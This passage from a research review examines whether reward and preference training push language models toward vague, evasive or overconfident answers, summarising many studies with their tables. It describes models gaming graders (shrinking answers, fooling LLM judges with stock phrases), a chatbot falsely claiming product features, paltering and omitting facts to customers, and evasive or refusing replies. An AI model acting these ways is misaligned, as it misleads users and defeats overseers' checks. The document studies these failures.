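These changes look like sensible caution about unfamiliar subjects. The example about a famous film is harder to interpret. In a summary of the first *Hobbit* film, the earlier model placed Bilbo Baggins's home in Hobbiton, and the trained one placed it in the Shire, the wider region around it. The trained model could probably still have named Hobbiton. But it also added the name of the actor who plays Bilbo, and a single sentence can't show a general tendency. Finding one would require grading how specific the places and dates are in many answers from both models.

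### When answers did shrink

A more recent experiment produced the loss of detail that Chen and colleagues warn about. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 points for answers with little information and another 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text.

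The table shows results for two models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Model and test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Qwen, questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
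| MiMo, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19% → 27% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 85% → 91% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| MiMo, questions about a supplied document | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85% → 94% | 12.1 → 5.1 |

For Qwen's biographies, the shorter answers were clearly better, because most of the original claims were false. But on LongFact, 90% of Qwen's claims were already correct, and training removed about two false claims per answer along with six true ones.

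The questions about a supplied document are the best evidence that the models said less than they could have. The document gave them the information, yet MiMo's answers lost more than half of their correct claims. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, and a short answer can be enough for a question about one document. Still, Wang and colleagues consider brief, uninformative answers a common failure in their experiments and call it reward hacking.

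A rough calculation shows why the 0.2-point penalty for thin answers was too weak to prevent this. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with one claim earns 0.95 on average, or 0.75 after the full penalty. A rich answer avoids the penalty, but one with six claims has only a 74% chance of being free of errors, so it earns about 0.74 on average. The model therefore earns a higher average reward by making one claim than by making six or more.

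Wang and colleagues tried two other remedies. In the first, a judge compared each answer with one from the original model and rewarded the more informative answer. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones. The second directly rewarded the number of claims relative to the number in the original model's answer. Answers became longer, but they were the least accurate of all.

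Several differences could explain why these answers shrank and those of Chen and colleagues did not. Here, an answer with even one false claim lost the whole point. Wang and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which would have kept the answers closer to their old length. They taught their models to refuse as well, and Qwen declined about 30% of the requests for biographies. If the average of 8 claims counts those refusals as answers with no claims, the biographies it did write averaged about 11.

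For short questions, Wang and colleagues compared each reply with a reference answer. A match earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer nothing. A coarse answer that didn't match also earned nothing, so a model with less than a 10% chance of matching the reference would score higher on average by refusing. On SimpleQA, where Qwen almost never knew the answer, the share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 13% and the share of correct ones from 2.7% to 1.8%, nearly all because the model switched to refusing.

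MiMo's training on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, suggests that caution is also quicker to learn than facts. In the first 40 of about 100 steps, the model gave far fewer wrong answers, but its accuracy rose only slightly. Most of the gain in accuracy came later.

### Which shortcut a model finds first

A model can raise its score by omitting claims, refusing, changing the subject or giving less specific answers, but it may not learn all four. In some experiments, models learned a cruder shortcut than any of these. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to explain its answers and rewarded explanations that a larger model judged to be factually correct. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the small model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, which is true but far too general to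 help. When the researchers added a reward for varied wording, the model stopped repeating itself but began to leave its explanations unfinished.

An LLM judge can also accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). These answers were stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the judge marked them correct.

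Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can predict the winning shortcut before training starts. Their idea is that training can reinforce a pattern only when the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such answers at each training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

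Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, meaning that about 3.1 answers per step use it and fool the judge. A pattern that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The model should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge catches that pattern far more often.

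Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using seven judges. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as isolated symbols and bare assertions that the answer is correct. The model produced these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added such answers to its earlier training data at different rates.

The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them, and the pattern that the model produced most often came first in only two. Six further runs used just two planted patterns, chosen so that the judge accepted the more frequent one less often. In every one of these runs, the model again first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

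All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with the others in its group, so a reward counts for more when few answers earn one. If the judge accepts one of the eight answers in a group, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5, but if it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. Models might therefore learn to give coarse answers mainly from questions they can rarely answer precisely.

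Lyu and colleagues studied only degenerate text in mathematics, with a single small model, so applying their results to coarse answers is an inference. Unlike degenerate text, a coarse answer is true, so a judge that accepts it has made no mistake. But the training update depends on the reward, not on why it was given, so the same arithmetic should apply.

Suppose a grader accepts any true date for Bils's birth, and the model replies with the year in 2% of its answers and the decade in 0.1%. If the year is right 80% of the time and the decade 95%, the year's exposure is 4.1 and the decade's is 0.24. Training should reinforce the year first, although the decade is more likely to be right. The lowest exposure of any pattern the model exploited in the main runs was 1.92, so in a short run the model might never learn to favor the decade. Models' habit of giving specific answers to short factual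 questions may therefore protect them from strategic vagueness.

The protection may not last. In several of the runs, Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern spread after the first, and the judge always accepted the second more often. Once most of the model's answers about Bils give the year, the average reward is about 0.8, and any answer that gives the correct decade still earns more than that. If the model keeps producing a few such answers, longer training could gradually shift it from giving the year to giving the decade.

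## What training on human preferences did

Whether a preference reward encourages vagueness depends on which answers people prefer. In the United Nations experiment, most participants preferred a narrow range that was wrong to a wide one that was right. If the people who rate answers for AI developers share that preference, training on their choices should make models' answers more precise and more often wrong.

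### How raters differ from other listeners

Participants in that experiment knew the true figure and compared two ranges for it. Raters usually compare two whole responses and often have no quick way to check them, so the precision of one date may hardly affect their choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues that when raters see a mix of strengths and weaknesses, they judge by whichever quality stands out. Time pressure can also make them rely on superficial features.

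Raters who can't check answers should find precise ones even more attractive, but only if they notice how precise an answer is, which they may not do in a long response.

Raters may also have written instructions, which ordinary listeners lack. Words such as "helpful" and "honest" leave room for interpretation, as the same paper points out. For Mark Bils's date of birth, a rater who cares most about honesty might prefer "1958" to a doubtful full date, while one who cares most about helpfulness might prefer the full date. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that the wording and format of written criteria can affect LLM judges' scores.

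*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some early evidence on what raters care about. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores to 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A second group marked specific kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did.

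Raters' general impressions of a response also affected how they judged its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that models had written for a different request. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false.

### The cost of sounding unsure

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive responses. They also gave the cautious responses the lowest overall scores.

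The researchers checked a sample of the responses themselves, leaving out refusals. They found fewer factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers, however, thought the cautious responses contained more errors, so a reward based on their ratings would have discouraged those responses even though they were more accurate.

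Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested whether people dislike doubt or are drawn to certainty. They showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI system's reply. People chose to rely on the reply nearly 90% of the time, whether it began with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", or a plain "The answer is". When it began with an expression of doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The results therefore point to a dislike of doubt rather than an attraction to certainty.

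Looking something up is a sensible response to "I'm not sure", so this experiment doesn't show that people thought the uncertain replies were bad. But Zhou and colleagues also examined the human preference data that developers use for training, and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

The same bias appears in reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When an answer is wrong, a good reward model should prefer the hedged version. Each model was tested on four sets of questions, and in 19 of the 20 combinations, it usually preferred the unhedged version of a wrong answer. On school mathematics, one of the strongest reward models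 chose the hedged version less than 1% of the time.

The reward models also ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when only the correct answer had a hedge.

The penalty for hedging seems to come largely from the hedging words themselves. Fein and colleagues identified a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from plain ones. When they removed it, the average penalty for hedging a correct answer almost disappeared, and the reward models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

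None of these experiments compared a precise answer with a coarse one. A model penalized for expressing doubt, as in "perhaps 22 March 1958", could avoid the penalty by saying either "22 March 1958" or "1958". Gaertig and Simmons found that people who disliked unsure-sounding advisers did not object to ranges. If raters react the same way, preference training might lead a model to replace some of its hedges with confident coarse answers, though none of these studies tested this.

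### Reward models that prefer general statements

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reactions to vagueness more directly. They had GPT-4o write two answers of roughly equal length to each of 100 questions about research on language technology. One answer touched briefly on many aspects of the topic, and the other covered the most relevant aspect in depth. They illustrate the difference with a question about the benefits of exercise. The vague answer is that exercise "helps with weight" and "supports health", while the specific one is that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes.

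Four reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time on average. Their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Three LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than the human judges did.

Human taste may not protect models from vagueness, because a reward model can score general answers higher even when people prefer specific ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may have penalized them less in the data used to train reward models.

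The experiment has several weaknesses. The human judges were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about; they were used because the questions required expert knowledge. With only 100 pairs, the 61% could easily be off by ten percentage points. The vague answers also covered more topics, and in the paper's main example the vague answer is a list with a heading for each point. The same reward models preferred structured answers to unstructured ones 89.5% of the time, so the list format may explain some of their apparent preference for vague answers.

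Reward models don't reliably reward extra detail either. Older ones often gave higher scores to long answers, and developers have since tried to correct this. Fein and colleagues found that some newer ones penalize length. One ranked correct solutions to mathematics problems above wrong ones 81% of the time when the correct solutions were concise, but only 56% of the time when a model had rewritten them to be longer. A preference reward meant to stop answers from shrinking may therefore make them even shorter.

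### Training a shopping assistant to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what preference training does to a model's claims. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth.

The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group. In its scenario, a customer sees three products, such as televisions, and wants one with a particular feature. A chatbot has a list of eight features for each product, though some are marked "not specified". The customer can't see the list and has to ask the chatbot.

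A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated human preferences by playing the customer. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, and chose the better of two such conversations. The researchers trained each chatbot on 10,000 of these choices. The chatbots were versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, both small even at the time.

In *RLHS*, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose during training while the value of its purchases fell. Value was scored as −1 for a purchase without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before judging the conversation, satisfaction and value rose together. This fits the argument that delay rewards overconfident answers, because the main difference was when the customer learned the outcome.

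*Machine Bullshit* used three descriptions of the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios. In one, the product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked that feature, and the third didn't specify. An LLM judge then recorded whether the chatbot claimed the product had the feature, claimed it didn't, or left the matter uncertain. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b before and after preference training.

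| Chatbot's information | Claimed the product had the feature | Left it uncertain | Claimed the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The share of uncertain replies fell sharply in every row, whereas it would have risen if training had taught the chatbot to be cautious. When the information was missing, the chatbot usually admitted this before training, but afterwards it usually claimed that the product had the feature. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way, with uncertain replies about missing information falling from 61.7% to 10.9%.

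Liang and colleagues also tested whether training had confused the chatbot or only changed what it told customers. They asked it directly whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as the options, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the chatbot's beliefs and its claims. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly or contradict them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are unrelated.

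Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had mainly stopped reporting what it believed. The measure is least convincing in cases where the information was missing, because the question offered no "not specified" option.

### More false claims and more evasive wording

The same training also made the chatbot's wording more evasive. Liang and colleagues had an LLM judge look for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric (fluent text with no substance), weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement), paltering (true statements used to mislead), and unverified claims (confident statements without evidence).

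The table shows the increase in each after preference training. Besides the shopping scenarios, the researchers used 2,400 scenarios with assistants in 100 different roles and a set of questions about politics. The last column shows how well people agreed when they labelled replies themselves, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Kind of language | Shopping | Assistant roles | Political questions | Agreement between people |
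|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% | 0.18 |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% | 0.03 |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% | 0.11 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% | 0.18 |

False commitments and evasive wording increased together. In one example, a customer wanted a television with HDR, a feature that improves contrast, but the chatbot's information didn't specify whether any of the three televisions had it. Before training, the chatbot said it didn't know and suggested checking the product page, though it still recommended one of the televisions. After training, it said two of them were "likely to have HDR capability" and "might" meet the requirement.

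"Likely" is a false claim because the chatbot had no evidence for it. "Might" is literally true and leaves the question as open as "I don't know" does, but a customer would take "I don't know" as a warning and "might" as encouragement to buy. A simulated customer that judged the conversation before learning the truth could reward both the false answer and the evasive one, because both made the product sound suitable.

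The chatbot also misled customers by leaving things out. Another customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The untrained model correctly recommended one that cost $302. The trained model recommended a $268 one that "may meet your requirement". It didn't mention that its information didn't specify that vacuum's filter type, or that the $302 vacuum definitely had a HEPA filter.

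Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language reduced the value of customers' purchases. After training, paltering did the most harm, lowering the value by 0.89 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 before training. Weasel words lowered it by 0.15 before training and had no clear effect afterwards.

The results for weasel words are also the least certain. When 1,200 people labelled replies in 30 scenarios, they agreed about weasel words barely more than chance. The LLM judge matched the majority's label 83% of the time, but most replies had the same label, so a judge could match many of them without being good at identifying weasel words.

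In a follow-up study, people read the judge's reasoning and agreed with its labels for weasel words 90% of the time. Seeing the reasoning probably influenced them, as the researchers acknowledge. The fall in uncertain replies doesn't depend on these labels, but it relies on a language model's reading of the chatbot's claims.

"Might have HDR" is a hedge rather than a coarse answer, because it still names the same feature. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether preference training makes answers coarser. It does show that evasive wording can increase alongside overclaiming, so a researcher who counts words such as "may" and "some" could mistake a bolder model for a more cautious one.

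### Evasiveness on sensitive questions

Models can also be vague because developers train them to avoid causing harm or offence. This training should affect different questions than accuracy rewards do. A model that knows a political party's policy on immigration gains no accuracy by being vague about it, but a vague answer may seem less likely to offend.

Training for harmlessness produced this kind of evasiveness early on. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that their previous assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. They blamed their crowdworkers' ratings, which had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced those ratings with a language model's judgments, based on written principles, to train an assistant that would explain its objections to a request.

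The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study strongly disliked refusals, but the requests they saw were reasonable. Raters may well reward evasion when a request seems dangerous and penalize it when the request is ordinary. A model that can't reliably tell the two kinds of request apart may become evasive about harmless subjects.

More recently, *Machine Bullshit* tested five widely used 2024 models on political questions. Weasel words were the most common of the four kinds of misleading language. They appeared in 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to questions about political opinions and 83% of GPT-4o-mini's, with the other models in between. On one set of questions about conspiracy theories, GPT-4o-mini used them in 91% of its replies. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these figures may not describe current ones.

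The figures may also overstate how evasive the models were, because the judge's instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as examples of weasel words. A fair summary of a political dispute is likely to contain several of them. For example, "Some economists think the tax would reduce investment" may be the most accurate way to put the point.

It isn't clear that harmlessness training caused the evasive wording, because the researchers had no versions of these five models without that training. Another possible cause is that a preference reward encourages a habit in one setting, which then spreads to sensitive subjects. This apparently happened with the small shopping chatbot, which used more weasel words on political questions after extra training that had nothing to do with politics or safety.

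### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by how expert it sounds. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on an extreme version of this. They gave Qwen3-8B yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward ignored whether the answer was correct, and even whether there was one. It was:

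*R* = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

Each quantity is the number of standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. The table gives the results on 320 test questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
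| Correct, among answers given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

One question was about a contract clause, and the correct answer was yes. Before training, the model replied only "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words explaining the clause but did not answer the question.

The fall in accuracy came entirely from missing answers. The trained model got a higher share of its answers right, but it answered only about 35 questions, too few to show that it had kept its legal ability. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right.

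Sahoo and Shenk argue that not answering is an optimal strategy under any reward that depends only on surface features and does not penalize abstention. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. A long response with an answer could have scored as well as a long one without, so the reward encouraged the model to write more but did not directly encourage it to withhold its conclusion.

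The answers may be missing simply because the researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens and the answer had to come last. The reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which was more than would fit, and by the end of training the average response filled the limit exactly. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

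Length had the smallest weight in the reward but changed the most. Lyu and colleagues' work on shortcuts suggests this happened because training can reinforce only what a model already does. The untrained model's responses varied in length, so there were always longer ones to reward, but the model rarely cited a case, which left few citations to reward.

This experiment is related to the argument about accuracy rewards but doesn't test it, because correct answers earned no reward. A yes-or-no question also leaves no room for a useful coarse answer, since the only answer coarser than "yes" is "yes or no". In both cases, though, the reward includes no penalty for failing to tell the asker what they wanted to know. Sahoo and Shenk propose adding such a penalty, or a reward for correct answers large enough to make a short correct answer competitive with a long empty one.

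## How precise models' answers are, and whether models know more than they say

Most experiments on training have counted a model's claims or looked for evasive words, but neither method shows whether the model could have been more precise. Showing that requires measuring both how precise the model's answers are and how precise they could be given what it knows. Researchers have made more progress on measuring the precision of answers than on measuring what models know.

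### Marking answers against a list

Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels", because most question sets store answers at only one level of detail. They took an existing set of questions about people, places and works, and looked up a short description of each in the database Wikidata. They then had PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, use the descriptions to list acceptable answers to each question, from most to least specific. For where the journalist Toby Shapshak studied, the list is "Rhodes University", "Makhanda, South Africa" and "South Africa".

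This produced 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each. The researchers checked 358 answers by hand and found that all were true. About 6% of cases had trivial answers, such as "a music label" when the question asked for a music label, and about 9% had answers out of order.

GRANOLA scores answers for accuracy and informativeness. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any answer on the list. The informativeness score, described earlier, falls with each step towards a coarser answer. "I don't know" scores zero for informativeness and is excluded from the accuracy calculation.

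It would take less work to keep one reference answer and have software rate how close in meaning the model's answer is. Yona and colleagues tried this with BLEURT, a standard tool. Answers that matched the reference averaged 0.83, true but coarser answers 0.28, and wrong answers 0.26. A model trained with such a tool as its reward would earn little more for "1958" than for a false date.

With ordinary decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next word, PaLM 2-L matched the most specific answer on 49.5% of questions. Accepting less specific answers raised its accuracy by only 5.6 points. The gain would have been much larger if the model had been retreating into vague answers.

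### Stating what several answers share

Yona and colleagues then tested whether the model had coarser knowledge that its usual answers didn't show. In their method, decoding with response aggregation, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and a language model then states what the answers have in common. ChatGPT's three dates for Mark Bils agreed only on the year, so the method should produce "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the output is "I don't know". Drawing more answers, or making them more random, produces more disagreement, which tends to make the final answer coarser.

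With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. The table compares the method with two alternatives for PaLM 2-M, a smaller version of the model. The figures are approximate, and the first column is the remainder after subtracting the others.

| Method | Finest answer | Coarser but true | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
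| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 39% | 5% | 36% | 20% |
| Combining several answers | 37% | 20% | 36% | 7% |

Both changes to the ordinary method removed about the same number of errors. Allowing "I don't know" mostly replaced the errors with that response, while combining answers mostly replaced them with true answers. But combining answers also lowered the share of questions that got the most specific answer by about 8 points. On some questions the model's usual answer was exactly right, but its other attempts disagreed with it, so the combined answer was less specific than it needed to be. It is hard to say whether the model knew those answers or was lucky.

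The benefit was greatest for obscure subjects. As the people and places in the questions became less popular, measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages, the share of answers that were correct at the finest level of detail fell steeply, while the share correct at any level of detail levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that the model had some knowledge of obscure subjects, but that it was less detailed.

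They also note that coarse answers are easier to guess, which weakens this conclusion. A model that has never heard of someone with a Russian-sounding name can say "Russia" for the birthplace and will often be right. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from guessing.

In these results, models from 2023 gave more precise answers than their knowledge supported, which is the opposite of strategic vagueness. Training methods have changed a great deal since then, so the finding is a baseline for later models but can't establish how those models behave.

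### Wrong answers and right ones in 2026

Ellinger and colleagues made a more recent comparison using Granuscore, their automatic measure of coarseness. They gave 16,689 questions from four public sets to five models whose parameters anyone can download, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to the large DeepSeek V3.2. They ran one model both with and without written reasoning. An LLM judge sorted the replies using SimpleQA's grading instructions. The table shows average scores, where 100 is the coarsest. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

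| Text scored | Correct replies | Wrong replies | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's reply | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Reply minus reference | 10.2 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

Wrong answers were 3.6 points more specific than correct ones, about a third of the difference between giving someone's birthplace as San Diego and giving it as California. Ellinger and colleagues suggest that models often match the level of detail the question implies when they should adjust it to their confidence. If so, models in 2026 still tended to be too precise when they were unsure.

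The averages are weak evidence for that, because the questions differed too. The reference answers were 13.6 points more precise for the questions the models got wrong. A question that calls for an exact date is harder than one that calls for a country, so a model that simply answers at the requested level of precision will give more precise answers to the questions it gets wrong.

Differences between the four sets add to the problem. The models averaged 5% correct on FACTS Parametric and 8% on SimpleQA, where reference answers are fine-grained, but 30% on SQuAD and 43% on TruthfulQA, where they are coarser. When results are pooled, the wrong answers come disproportionately from the sets that require more detail.

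The last row of the table even shows the opposite. Wrong replies were 20 points coarser than the reference answers, while right replies were 10 points coarser. Part of any gap between replies and reference answers arises because a reference answer is usually a bare name or date, while a model may reply in a full sentence that includes more general words. The gap also predicts failure only weakly. A score based on it distinguishes a randomly chosen failed reply from a randomly chosen correct one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

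Non-answers score high because Granuscore gives 100 to text in which it finds nothing to score, and a phrase such as "I don't know" names no person, place or date. SimpleQA's instructions also class a true but coarse answer as not attempted, so the non-answers may include some replies like "the 1950s".

Even a perfect comparison of averages couldn't reveal strategic vagueness, because it doesn't show what each model knew. The answer "the 1950s" gets the same score whether or not the model knows the exact year.

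### How often leading models guess

The best available figures for the strongest models are about guessing and abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models can't search the web and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

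Unusually, the test has a separate grade for coarse answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is graded "partially correct" and earns zero, the same as declining to answer.

When the test appeared in November 2025, most models guessed freely. Only one of the 36 models attempted fewer than 65% of the questions, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for a revised version of the test, shows how much has changed. The table combines figures from both and includes some shares calculated by subtraction.

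| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partially correct or declined | Wrong, as a share of all that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the revised version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Fable 5.2's 79% is therefore a large advance in knowledge. But when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

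Other leading models are far more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right, and a partial answer or none to the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next lowest rate, 8%, so a low rate indicates caution rather than knowledge.

How often a model abstains can also change from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on the public questions from this test. Mythos 5.1 abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That was slightly lower than Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

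The prompt matters as well. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that five models answered 98.3% of the factual questions that gave them all the information they needed, and gave wrong answers to 38.5% of those questions. Most of the 12 abstentions were on multiple-choice questions whose options were missing. Even when the researchers removed the name or thing a question was about, the models asked for clarification only about a third of the time.

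None of these figures shows how often leading models choose to give vague answers. The leaderboard's error rate groups partial answers with abstentions, and Anthropic graded responses only as correct, incorrect or abstentions. The questions in AA-Omniscience also specify the form of the answer, so models have little reason to choose how precise to be. A better test would ask open questions, such as "When was Mark Bils born?", and grade the replies against a GRANOLA-style list.

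### What would show strategic vagueness

The wording of an answer can't establish that a model is being strategically vague, because that depends on what the model knows and why it answers as it does. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on hidden intentions in language models, uses an LLM judge to label replies as strategically vague. The judge is given only the question and the reply, and looks for signs such as "experts say". It might flag a fair summary of a real dispute, and it can't tell whether a model that answers "the 1950s" knows the exact year.

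Three kinds of experiment would provide better evidence:

- **Ask directly.** The model gives a coarse answer to an open question, but gives the finer one correctly when someone asks for it.
- **Change the scoring.** The model's grain size changes when the scoring rule does, while its knowledge stays the same.
- **Change the checking.** The model's grain size depends on whether it has reason to expect that someone will check the answer.

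No published study appears to have used any of these to examine how specific models' factual answers are. Several have done something similar with abstention, yes-or-no claims or messages in games.

### Asking for the year directly

Yona and colleagues suggest doing this by changing "When was Mark Bils born?" to "In what year was Mark Bils born?" But a model can get the year right by luck, and the decade even more easily.

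Suppose a developer has trained a model with a reward that accepts any true date, however vague. A researcher asks the model when each of 1,000 economists was born. For 400 of them it gives only a decade, and 320 of those decades are right. The researcher then asks for the birth year of each of the 400, each in a new conversation, and the model gets 140 right.

To estimate how many correct answers are lucky guesses, the researcher repeats the open question with the names blanked out. Suppose the model gives the right decade for 320 of 400 economists, and its most common guess for an unnamed economist is right 20% of the time. If *D* is the number of people whose decade the model got right without guessing, then *D* + 0.2 × (400 − *D*) = 320, so *D* is 300. The model guessed for the other 100 and got about 20 right.

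A model that knows only the decade has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of guessing the year. One that knows neither the decade nor the year has a 2% chance (0.2 × 0.1). If *Y* is the number of people whose year the model knew, then *Y* + 0.1 × (300 − *Y*) + 0.02 × 100 = 140, so *Y* = 120.

| What the model knew | People | Right about the decade | Right about the year when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 120 | 120 | 120 |
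| Only the decade | 180 | 180 | 18 |
| Neither | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 320 | 140 |

On these numbers, 30% of the model's decade answers were less specific than its knowledge supported, and 45% matched what it knew. In the remaining 25%, even the decade was a guess, and the model should have been vaguer or said nothing. From chance variation alone, the number of answers in which the model knew the year but gave only the decade could be anywhere between about 100 and 140.

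The calculation assumes that the model either knows a year or doesn't. But the model would also get 140 answers right if it were 35% sure of every person's year, and then naming the decade would be sensible if the asker wanted a reliable answer. The researcher can tell the two cases apart by asking for each year 20 times. If the model knows 120 of the years, it should get those right almost every time and do badly on the rest, whereas if it is 35% sure throughout, it should be right about 7 times out of 20 for each person.

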